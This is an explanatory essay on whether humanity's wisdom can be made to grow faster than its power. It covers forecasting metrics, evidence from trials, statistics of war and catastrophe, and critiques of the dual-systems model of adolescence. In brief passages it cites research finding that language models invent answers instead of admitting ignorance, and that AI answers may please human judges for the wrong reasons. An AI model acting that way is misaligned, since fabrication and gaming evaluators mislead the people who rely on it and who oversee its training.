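# Can a civilization be made wiser on purpose, and what would count as evidence?

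## The claim that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom

Civilizational wisdom is the capacity of a society, or of humanity as a whole, to see its situation accurately, weigh what matters, act on that judgment and correct its mistakes. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, scientists and philosophers have argued that this capacity lags behind humanity's power to change and damage the world. Many of them compare humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to do serious harm but not yet sensible enough to avoid it. Some also propose ways to help humanity mature faster, through forecasting tournaments, assemblies of ordinary citizens, and artificial intelligence (AI) that helps people reason.

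The astronomer Carl Sagan did much to popularize the comparison. He was writing about "technological adolescence" in *Smithsonian Magazine* by 1978, according to Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he used the phrase to explain why a radio signal from another civilization would matter even before anyone decoded it. A society slightly less advanced than humanity has no radio telescopes, so any sender is probably far ahead and must have lived through the period in which a technical species can destroy itself. One message would prove that survival is possible, though not that it is likely. Until a message comes, as Sagan pointed out, humanity knows the history of only one civilization.

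Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, attributed many modern dangers to humanity becoming powerful without becoming equally wise. His dates for two of these dangers show a lag of about four decades between creating them and understanding them. Chemists invented CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but researchers did not discover that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not grasp the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Humanity responded fairly quickly once it knew the danger of CFCs, with a worldwide ban taking effect fifteen years after the discovery, which is some evidence that it learns. Sagan had already acknowledged this possibility in *Our Technological Adolescence*, a commentary for the tenth anniversary of the television series *Cosmos*. The thaw between the superpowers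 and the first arms reductions suggested to him that humanity had perhaps "decided to choose life", though some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained and the steps to protect the atmosphere were "too small and too slow".

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this idea in an argument about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) holds that the first atomic bomb gave humanity the power to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He also compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old with a life expectancy of eighty, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000.

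The calculation of humanity's age in human terms is less helpful than it looks, because the answer depends on the lifespan assumed. *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years, and by that standard humanity is about eight years old. If humanity survives for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, it is now less than a week old. (Ord writes of humanity's "earliest infancy" when he has the longer future in view.) The comparison rests on behaviour, which Ord (2020) emphasizes in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*. On the million-year scale, the time between two elections is a few hours of a human life, so governments that look no further than the next election resemble a teenager who stakes the rest of his life on what happens this afternoon. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, which is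 his judgment rather than a measured frequency.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the comparison in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay begins with the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei sees powerful AI as humanity's "rite of passage". He is more guarded than Ord about whether wisdom lags behind power, and finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for powerful AI. He proposes specific defences, such as export controls on chips, but he bases his expectation that humanity will pass the test on its character and its way of finding strength and wisdom "seemingly at the last minute".

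In principle, people could close a gap between power and wisdom by limiting their power or by becoming wiser. All three writers reject giving up technology. Sagan thought a society that gave it up would be unstable and would need a tyranny to enforce the decision, Ord regards technology as essential to humanity's potential, and Amodei considers even a substantial slowdown untenable. Anyone who agrees with them has to hope that wisdom can grow faster.

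### Three claims in one

The adolescence comparison bundles together three claims:

1. Humanity's power has grown fast.
2. Its wisdom has not kept pace.
3. Wisdom could catch up, as it does in a person who grows up.

Few people would dispute that humanity's power has grown. Ord notes that within six years of Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War combined.

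The lag in wisdom is much harder to establish, and some of the best evidence against a simple version of it comes from Ord. Before the Industrial Revolution one person in ten could read and write, and now more than eight in ten can. Over the past few centuries reformers have won recognition for the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities, and violence has lost much of its moral acceptance. Ord warns against choosing examples from history to tell a flattering story, but he thinks the improvement in moral thinking is real. This is consistent with his claim that wisdom lags behind power if he means that wisdom has grown more slowly. Testing that would require measuring both, and although physicists can state the energy of a bomb, there is no agreed index of wisdom. The claim may well be true, but at present it rests on examples such as near-misses with nuclear weapons.

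The hope that wisdom will catch up with power depends most on the analogy with adolescence. Parents expect a reckless sixteen-year-old to calm down because they have seen many others do so, but nobody has watched another civilization grow up. A civilization may also develop differently from a teenager. The dual-systems model, a leading theory of teenage risk-taking, concerns the order in which two brain systems mature, and a civilization has neither system. Even in individuals, wisdom does not reliably come with age. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022), a review of the psychology of wisdom, reports that studies comparing people of different ages have found that wisdom rises with age, falls with age, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or has no relationship to age.

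### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Those contradictory results come partly from disagreement about what to measure. Some psychologists treat wisdom as a kind of expertise or a way of thinking. In the Berlin model, people think aloud about a problem such as that of a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to move out of her family home at once. Raters look for knowledge of life, awareness that values and circumstances differ, and recognition of uncertainty. Other researchers emphasize personality more, especially compassion and a willingness to see things from several sides. A third group studies wisdom as something people gain by reflecting on hard experiences.

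Correlations between tests of wisdom seldom exceed 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although tests of the same quality should rank people in much the same order. Glück and Weststrate still think the theories of wisdom are compatible. When raters scored people's accounts of difficult episodes in their lives by the criteria of four theories, the ratings correlated at 0.70 to 0.80. This lends their view some support, but a halo effect could produce the same pattern, because a rater who admires a story may score it higher on every criterion.

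In their own model, knowledge and reflection lead to wise behaviour in a hard situation only if the person also stays calm, curious and concerned for others. They describe a wise person as someone who first gets an unbiased picture of the problem, then looks for a solution that balances the interests involved, and then tries it out, evaluates it and refines it. They would call this behaviour wise even when it ends badly, because some situations have no good way out. A good outcome can also be luck, so the fact that humanity got through the Cold War is weak evidence that it was wise.

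*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, starts from the problems that call for wisdom. Calculation cannot settle these problems because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation keeps changing. People use what the article calls object-level strategies (rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold, and formal methods) to produce candidate answers. But such strategies conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice. People therefore also need metacognitive strategies, ways of managing their own thinking, to find the information a strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because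 he knows more about the patient's history. She uses metacognition to recognize the limits of her object-level medical knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues make the same complaint about AI that Sagan and Ord make about humanity. They argue that AI's wisdom has not kept pace with its intelligence. Their evidence is that language models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge both their own abilities and the strength of the evidence they have. They leave open whether wiser machines would make people wiser. People might use them as an aid to judgment, or hand judgment over to them and get worse at it.

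### From a wise person to a wise civilization

It is not obvious that a civilization can be wise. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) describes two views of how a group can have a virtue. On the first, a group is wise when most of its members are. On the second, wisdom can lie in how a group works. Sandberg's example is science, whose procedures remove errors that individual scientists would have kept because they are biased and fallible. The second view is more useful here, and it weakens the comparison with adolescence, since people had to invent the scientific method rather than acquire it with age. A society that adopts a better procedure could become wiser without much change in any of its members.

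Sandberg doubts that humanity yet has enough control over its actions to count as a fully autonomous agent, since it consists of states with no authority above them. But these states sometimes act together, as they did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs. We can therefore describe humanity as having more or less of a capacity without assuming that it has a mind.

The psychological accounts suggest four such capacities: forming accurate beliefs, weighing values, acting, and correcting errors. The first three follow the steps that Glück and Weststrate describe. The fourth covers their cycle of trying and refining, as well as the checking of results that Johnson and colleagues describe.

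Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 illustrates several ways that leaders can fall short of wisdom. American leaders assumed that the Soviet Union would answer a conventional attack on Cuba with conventional weapons. They were mistaken about the facts, because they did not know that the island held more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Fidel Castro weighed values badly when he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to fire nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, knowing that this would destroy Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to avoid war but could not make his forces comply, and a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against Khrushchev's orders. President Kennedy had agreed in advance to strike at once if that happened, but he changed his mind when it did, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

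A measure that improves one capacity may leave the others unchanged. For example, better intelligence about the warheads would not have improved Castro's priorities.

### The proposals and the tools for judging them

Proposals for making societies wiser fall into three groups. Forecasting tournaments and similar schemes ask people to estimate the probabilities of future events, score their accuracy, and give decision makers the best forecasters' judgments. Deliberative bodies, such as citizens' assemblies, bring together people chosen by lot to hear evidence, argue and recommend a policy. AI-assisted reasoning uses AI to make forecasts, check arguments or help people who disagree find common ground.

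Much of the evidence about measures to make a civilization wiser depends on a few basic tools, including the randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance who receives a measure and then compare the two groups. People who volunteer for a weekend of political discussion are probably more open to argument than people who stay at home, so a plain comparison of the two would attribute to the weekend differences that existed before it began. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can randomly assign people, discussion groups or sometimes towns, but they have no second humanity to compare with ours, so applying a trial's results to a civilization is always an inference.

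Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Researchers test calibration often, partly because it is easy to measure. Johnson and colleagues observe that tests of metacognition have concentrated on it and do not yet capture the messier problems for which people need wisdom.

Calibration alone is also a low bar. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, deals with this. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions, and lower is better:

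Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. One who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 in the rainy town. Suppose a colleague says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies. She is just as well calibrated, but she averages 0.085 because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

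Squaring the error also means that a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she states the true chance.

Some published studies use Brier's original version of the score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. A yes-or-no question then counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The 80% forecast scores 0.08 on that scale, and the 50% forecast scores 0.50. A score of 0.20 may therefore be respectable or excellent depending on the version. Even after conversion to the same scale, scores from different studies cannot be compared, because one study's questions may be about near-certainties and another's about coin-flips. A fair comparison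 requires two forecasters, or two methods, to be scored on the same questions.

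## What would show that a civilization had become wiser

When supporters of a forecasting tournament or a citizens' assembly say that it makes a society wiser, they may mean only that the participants did well in a trial. They may also mean that the society now makes better decisions, or that it is safer. These claims need different evidence, and five tests help to keep them apart:

1. *Gain.* People or institutions that use the measure do better on a scored task than similar ones that do not.
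2. *Persistence.* The improvement lasts after the training has ended and the novelty has worn off.
3. *Transfer.* The improvement carries over to questions unlike those on which people practised.
4. *Use.* People with the power to decide take the better judgments into account, and some of their decisions change.
5. *Outcome.* Events turn out better than they would have without the measure.

A measure can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. For example, governments often use advice whose accuracy nobody has checked, so there is use without any known gain. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes the quality of weather forecasts, meaning how well they match the weather, from their value, meaning how much they benefit people who make decisions with them. A perfectly accurate frost warning has no value to a farmer who receives it after the frost.

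Trials in American cities show how a measure can pass the gain test but fail the use test. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities worked with the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that designs "nudges", such as clearer letters that get more people to respond. Randomised trials of the nudges showed each city which version of a message worked. The average nudge in trials by this team and a similar one raised the response by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8%, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results.

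DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues later asked the cities what they had done with the results of 73 trials (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024). The cities had adopted the nudge they tested after only 27% of the trials. They had gained reliable knowledge, but it barely affected what they did. They adopted ten of the 33 nudges that clearly worked (30%) and four of the 16 that had no effect or did harm (25%), whereas experts had predicted 47% and 11%. Habit mattered far more than evidence, as cities adopted 67% of the nudges that revised an existing message and 12% of those that required a new one.

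### What "accelerated" adds

Accelerating a society's wisdom can mean making it improve faster than it did before, or faster than the society's power grows. One can happen without the other. If judgment improves twice as fast as it did before, while weapons improve four times as fast as they did before, wisdom has accelerated but may still be falling further behind power.

To show that improvement has sped up, researchers need measurements from at least three dates, because two dates give only one rate. Even then, the answer can depend on whether they measure absolute or proportional change. Suppose a government's forecasters answer equally hard questions in three successive decades, and their Brier scores, which measure error, go from 0.20 to 0.14 to 0.09. Progress slowed in absolute terms, because the score fell by 0.06 and then by 0.05, but it accelerated in proportional terms, because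 the score fell by 30% and then by 36%.

Comparing wisdom with power is harder still, since they have no common unit. The yield of the largest bomb grew about a thousandfold in the nine years after Hiroshima. To improve a thousandfold on the Brier score of someone who always says 50%, a forecaster would typically have to give more than a 98% probability to what actually happened. But a world with bigger bombs may not need forecasters that accurate.

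One way to compare wisdom with power is to measure both by their effect on the yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose new technology would raise this risk from 1% to 1.03% in a year if people's judgment stayed the same. Wisdom keeps pace with power if better judgment cancels the increase, and it catches up if the risk falls below 1%. This gives the adolescence comparison a definite meaning, but nobody can observe the risk directly.

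Sagan's dates for CFCs and nuclear weapons suggest a cruder measure, the lag between creating a danger and discovering it. Shorter lags for newer technologies would be some evidence of faster learning. However, a technology from 2010 cannot yet have a recorded lag of more than sixteen years, because any danger that takes longer to discover has not been discovered yet. Recent lags would therefore look short even if people were learning no faster.

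### One humanity and few disasters

The outcome test is hardest to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no control group. Alliances, trade, living standards and nuclear arsenals all changed after 1945, and if the world has become safer since then, history alone cannot show which of these changes made it safer.

Catastrophes are also rare, so progress would be hard to detect even if nothing else changed. Suppose that the risk of a global disaster is 1% a year and that greater wisdom halves it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through a year without a disaster is then 0.995 instead of 0.99. Each calm year is slightly more likely at the lower risk, and *n* calm years in a row favour the lower figure by a factor of

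(0.995 / 0.99)ⁿ

An observer who started with no preference between the two figures would reach odds of only about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the lower one after 80 calm years. Reaching 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, would take about 595 calm years, and even the wiser world has only about a 5% chance of going that long without a disaster. A single disaster that left observers alive would favour the higher figure by 2 to 1, cancelling about 138 years of calm. Even if wisdom removed the risk entirely, it would still take about 300 calm years to reach 20 to 1.

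The same difficulty arises with the history of war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and classed those with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average until 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 on. Scholars call this decline the "long peace", and some credit the United Nations in part.

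To see whether luck could explain the change, Clauset simulated histories that kept the real dates of the wars but gave each war a size picked at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, some 64-year stretch had no more large wars than the five the world had from 1940 to 2003. If large wars continue at the postwar rate, it will take about another century to distinguish the long peace from luck by the usual statistical standard. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

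The wait is long partly because wars vary so much in size. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights varied in the same way around their real average, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of them might pass many tiny people and wrongly conclude that there were no giants.

Clauset told the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) that efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war", at least statistically speaking. The 2019 chapter makes the more careful claim that these efforts have not yet changed the figures enough for anyone to tell whether they are working. The chapter's reading is better because a test that needs another century of data can easily miss a real improvement.

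*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used another method and did find a change. An algorithm searched for dates when the pattern of deaths shifted, without any dates chosen in advance. It found shifts around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994, in both absolute deaths and deaths relative to world population. The shift around 1950 suggests that the long peace is more than luck. But the world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 shifts, so these could also mark the start and end of an unusually violent period, after which humanity returned to normal without becoming any wiser.

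### Disasters that leave no survivors

The calculation above treats calm years as evidence of low risk. Some researchers object that, for disasters that could kill everyone, survivors would find a calm past however great the danger was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use that term for the part of history that nobody could be alive to observe.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 200 planets like the Earth. The volcano erupts on 100 of them, and people survive on ten of those, as well as on the 100 planets with no eruption. Only ten of the 110 inhabited planets have an eruption in their past, so their historians would put the chance at one in eleven, which is 5.5 times too low. In general, if *P* is the chance of a disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving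 it, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates for events that would certainly end humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out the evidence that survival provides. Civilizations rarely last long where deadly eruptions are common, so people with a long history should suspect that they live somewhere fairly safe. With a long enough record, this cancels the effect of the missing disasters, and the observed frequency of eruptions is a good guide to the real risk.

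Thomas compares the problem to finding out how often a coin lands heads. Jacob flips the coin many times, and his dog, which sometimes barks when it sees heads, stays quiet. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he gets no more information about the coin from the dog's silence. Likewise, once historians have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal gives them no more information about how often volcanoes erupt.

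The idea of an anthropic shadow owes much of its appeal to another analogy, in which a woman whose fishing net has six-inch holes catches only large fish and so learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that it has no small fish, even though she could never have caught one. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is informative in the same way. A Martian who had watched the Earth for as long could have seen humanity die out, and would take its survival as a sign of low risk. People on Earth know the same facts, and it is hard to see why they should draw a different conclusion.

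Thomas's argument is convincing, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The dispute makes little practical difference for the period since 1945. If Thomas is right, 80 calm years favour the lower risk in the earlier example by only 1.5 to 1. If Ćirković and colleagues are right and nobody would survive the disaster, those years favour neither figure.

### Values and incentives

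No future event will settle how much a government should spend today on people who will be alive in 2200. For such problems, Johnson and colleagues argue that anyone testing an AI system's wisdom must judge its reasoning as well as the outcome. They suggest starting from tests designed for people, in which participants reflect on a dilemma and raters score their reflections. The same approach could show whether the members of a citizens' assembly had considered everyone with a stake in a decision, but not whether they had struck the right balance, because the raters also have values, usually those of their own time. In 1800, many raters would have marked down a panel for giving women's interests full weight.

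Scores also become less trustworthy once money or status depends on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The Brier score rewards honesty on each question, but it doesn't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions to look good. An agency that forecasts only near-certainties, giving 99% to events that happen 99% of the time, will average about 0.01. A minister who has promised better forecasts can therefore improve the agency's score by dropping the hard questions. Outsiders can prevent this by setting the questions and comparing the agency with rivals who answer the same ones. Ratings of reasoning are harder to protect, since people can learn which phrases the raters like. Johnson and colleagues see a similar danger in training AI, where an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

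### Substitutes for a second humanity

Near misses are the obvious substitute for disasters, because there are more of them. Suppose an industry has twenty dangerous incidents a year, independent of one another, and a reform halves the rate. A single year with ten incidents favours the lower rate over the old one by more than 20 to 1. This is one reason near-miss reports are so useful in aviation.

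Severe nuclear crises are much rarer. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) imagines someone in October 1962 who thinks that the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, and that there is a 4% chance of another crisis as bad. If the 4% is a yearly figure, the risk of war from such crises is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1% a year. It would take about 145 crisis-free years to show, at odds of 20 to 1, that the frequency of crises had halved. That is far less than 595 years, but still too long to guide policy. Counting crises would also miss any improvement in how leaders handle them. Such an improvement would lower the 25%, which is itself a guess. Reported near misses can increase when an organisation becomes wiser, because its staff feel safer admitting mistakes.

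Researchers can also compare many countries or towns. Simple comparisons can mislead, because a rich country may have both better planning and better hospitals. This makes it harder to check the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their readiness for epidemics, against what happened in a pandemic. If governments agree to random assignment, it removes this problem.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran such an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that a simple reminder letter gets more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the control group were sending reminders, and attending the session had raised the probability that a town sent them by 10 percentage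 points.

This is good evidence that leaders sometimes use research, and it is more encouraging than the record of the American cities. But reminder letters are cheap and simple. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have adopted them just because they heard of the idea, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. In a separate experiment on beliefs about early childhood programmes, about a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates after seeing a study's results. A mayor's choice about tax letters is also very different from a president's choice in a nuclear crisis.

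A government that intends to introduce a measure everywhere can still do so in stages and choose by lottery which regions go first. Researchers can then compare early and late starters in the same year, so that a recession or a pandemic affects both groups. They lose the comparison when the last region joins, which makes effects that take decades hard to detect. They will also underestimate the benefit if late starters copy early ones before their turn.

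Short-range forecasting questions give the fastest results. A tournament can score thousands of forecasts in a year, enough to show a gain in accuracy, and later rounds can test whether the gain persists. But checking directly whether skill at six-month questions transfers to fifty-year questions takes fifty years. A government also needs causal forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each of several policies, but it will see the result of only the policy it chooses.

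Even simple questions can mislead if researchers score them too soon. A question about whether a volcano will erupt by 2035 can close early only if the volcano erupts. The questions that have closed so far will therefore include too many events that happened, and forecasters who gave sensible low probabilities will look worse than they are. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports this survivorship bias in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Researchers can avoid it by scoring only questions whose original deadlines have passed.

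### What would count against acceleration

One failed measure would not rule out acceleration, since another might succeed. The case for it would be weaker if large trials of several kinds of measure showed that gains usually disappeared within a year or two, or when the questions changed. It would be weakened as much if decision makers randomly assigned to receive more accurate advice made much the same decisions as those who did not receive it. If towns or regions that won a measure by lottery had no fewer accidents, budget overruns or other countable failures than those that lost, supporters would also have to explain why. Small trials that find nothing should count for little, because they could easily miss a useful effect.

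Some findings would count against acceleration even if wisdom were growing. If forecasters' scores on equally hard questions improved at the same rate for decades, despite better training and tools, wisdom would not be growing faster than before. If the tools that improved judgment also helped people build dangerous technologies, and this raised the risk of catastrophe by more than better judgment lowered it, wisdom would be falling further behind power. Another decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against either finding, because in the earlier example it favours the lower risk by only about 1.05 to 1.

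## The dual-systems model of adolescence and its tests

The adolescence comparison relies on the familiar idea that teenagers develop an appetite for risk before they develop the judgment to handle it. The dual-systems model turns this idea into a theory that researchers have been testing for almost two decades. If a gap between drive and control does not explain why teenagers get into trouble, a similar gap is a poor starting point for explaining humanity's troubles.

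In 2008 the psychologist Laurence Steinberg published one version of the model, and B. J. Casey, Getz and Galvan published another. Both describe two brain systems. The socioemotional system, centred on a region deep in the brain called the ventral striatum, makes rewards and excitement attractive. The cognitive control system, which includes the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, holds back impulses and keeps longer-term aims in view. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, explain how these systems could make risk-taking rise and then fall:

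1. Around puberty, the brain remodels the pathways that carry dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, between the striatum and the prefrontal cortex.
2. Rewards become more attractive, and sensation seeking climbs to a peak in mid-adolescence.
3. Control improves as well, but gradually, and it peaks later.
4. Teenagers take more risks in the meantime. They take fewer as the socioemotional system calms down and control gets stronger.

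The two systems are different from "System 1" and "System 2", which refer to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people of any age.

In their version of the model, Casey's team expects the two systems to influence each other's development, whereas Steinberg expects them to develop separately. In a third version, by Luna and Wright, control reaches adult levels by mid-adolescence, and risk-taking comes from a reward drive stronger than an adult's. But all three hold that young people take more risks the further their sensation seeking runs ahead of their self-regulation, which Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019) call the imbalance hypothesis in *Mind the gap*.

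### Support for the model

The best-supported part of the model is its account of when the two traits change. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (Mercurio, García-López and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Sensation seeking declined in adulthood, while impulse control, concern for the future and resistance to peer pressure increased. *Parenting, Adolescent Sensation Seeking, and Subsequent Substance Use* reports that sensation seeking peaked at around 19 in international data from Steinberg's team. That is rather late for a theory about mid-adolescence. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite, 2017) reports a survey of 1,800 young Americans in which sensation seeking peaked at about 19 in males and 16 in females.

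Shulman, Smith, Steinberg and colleagues reviewed the research in 2016 and reaffirmed the model. Part of the case for it rests on studies in which sensation seeking and poor self-regulation each predict risk-taking when researchers hold the other constant. Meisel and colleagues point out that such studies show that both traits matter but provide no information about the gap between them. Most studies have also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grow up.

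Zhao, Milecki and colleagues (2025), in *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking*, did follow the same people, using up to nine years of data on 633 young Americans who were 12 to 21 at the start and drank little or no alcohol. By the age of 26, 238 of them had begun drinking heavily. The researchers looked for patterns linking brain scans to questionnaires and tests, and found three for the socioemotional system and four for control. Before they began drinking heavily, the 238 scored higher than the others on two of the three socioemotional patterns, though the differences were small (0.13 and 0.18 on a standardised scale). Their scores on the control patterns were similar to the others' at that stage, but one differed after heavy drinking had begun.

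Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional reactivity had outpaced control. But strong reactivity may make heavy drinking more likely whatever a person's level of control, a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well. They also sorted their measures into systems in a way that departs from the model, and they admit the sorting was subjective. They counted anxiety and having badly behaved friends as socioemotional, and sensation seeking as control, although sensation seeking is the model's main sign of a strong reward drive. Measured on its own, sensation seeking was higher from the beginning in the future heavy drinkers.

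### The first critics

Two researchers, Pfeifer and Allen, published three objections to the model in 2012, and Strang and colleagues answered them a year later.

Their first objection was that few studies had connected brain development with what teenagers do outside the laboratory. Strang and colleagues replied that brain-scanning studies were too small to do this. Even for a strong correlation of 0.5 between activity in a brain region and behaviour, a study needs about 60 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it at a strict threshold. Most studies of adolescents had fewer than 40 in each age group. "Untested is not the same as inaccurate," they wrote. That is fair, but they were conceding that a central claim had little direct support when the US Supreme Court had already drawn on adolescent neuroscience in criminal cases.

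Pfeifer and Allen also noted that activity in the reward system sometimes accompanies healthy behaviour, and that activity in the control system sometimes accompanies unhealthy behaviour. The model's proponents answered that they had never claimed otherwise. A strong reward drive can lead one teenager to drugs and another to work hard for good grades. A better ability to imagine the future also makes it easier to brood about it.

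The third objection was that the brain develops in more complicated ways than the model allows, and that some findings contradict the model. Strang and colleagues replied that most later studies had found a stronger response to rewards in adolescents than in adults. They also argued that immature control can show up as either less or more activity in the prefrontal cortex, because a teenager who doesn't try to exercise control will show less activity than an adult, and one who has to work harder at it will show more. This makes sense, but almost any result would then fit the model unless researchers decide in advance whether a task measures a failure to attempt control or the extra effort it takes, which the proponents admit is hard to do.

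### Risk-taking as a way to learn

Strang and colleagues complained that the critics had no alternative theory. Romer and colleagues supplied one in 2017, the Life-span Wisdom Model, which describes how three things change over a lifetime, rather than the dual-systems model's two. Exploration, driven by sensation seeking, peaks first. Cognitive control peaks in late adolescence or early adulthood and then slowly declines. Experience keeps accumulating, and it becomes wisdom as people learn to grasp the gist of a situation without working through the details. For example, an experienced person sees that unprotected sex is a bad idea even when the chance of catching HIV is low. On this theory, much teenage risk-taking gives people the experience they need to develop good judgment.

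The argument depends on separating kinds of risk-taking that researchers had often treated as one. When people know the odds, risk-taking falls steadily from childhood on. Given a choice between $2 for certain and an even chance of $4 or nothing, children gamble more than adolescents, and adolescents gamble more than adults. When the odds are unknown, adolescents are more willing than adults to take a chance. In one experiment, this brought adolescents closer to the choices that pay best on average, because adults disliked unknown risks so much that they passed up good bets. Acting without thinking does peak in adolescence, but Romer and colleagues attribute the peak to a minority whose self-control was already weak.

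Sensation seeking and impulsiveness also seem to have different consequences. Among teenagers in Philadelphia, sensation seekers tried drugs but usually did not become regular users, while impulsive teenagers were more likely to. *Are neural and behavioural measures of cognitive control associated with...* (Hunter, Skippen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term study in which adolescents with high sensation seeking and low impulsiveness had the highest incomes and well-being in early adulthood. Even drinking need not be a failure of self-control. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* points out that some teenagers drink deliberately and go to great lengths to do it.

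Romer and colleagues also object that many of the harms peak later than the dual-systems model predicts. In the United States, cigarette and marijuana use peak at about age 20, gonorrhoea and chlamydia peak between 20 and 24, and the share of driving deaths due to alcohol peaks between 21 and 34. By then control is near its best and sensation seeking is falling. One possible reply is that older teenagers have more opportunity to take risks, because adults supervise them less and the law lets them do more. This may well be right, but then the ages at which people come to harm are poor evidence of when the imbalance between sensation seeking and control is greatest.

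### How many teenagers fit the model?

If imbalance is a normal stage of growing up, most teenagers should go through it. The Life-span Wisdom Model expects a harmful imbalance only in a minority. Murray, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, compared these predictions with data on 1,522 young people in Zurich, who answered questions at 11, 13, 15, 17 and 20. A statistical procedure sorted them into groups that followed similar paths in sensation seeking, self-regulation and delinquency:

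| Group | Share of sample | Kinds of offence in a year, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Large imbalance | 7.4% | About three at the mid-teen peak |
| Slight imbalance | 38.7% | About one throughout |
| No imbalance | 53.7% | Fewer than one throughout |

Among boys alone, 9.9% were in the group with a large imbalance and high delinquency. No such group appeared among girls. One of the two models that fit the girls' data put 9.5% of girls in a group with a large imbalance, but their delinquency was only moderate. It rose gradually to about two kinds of offence at age 20, without a mid-teen peak.

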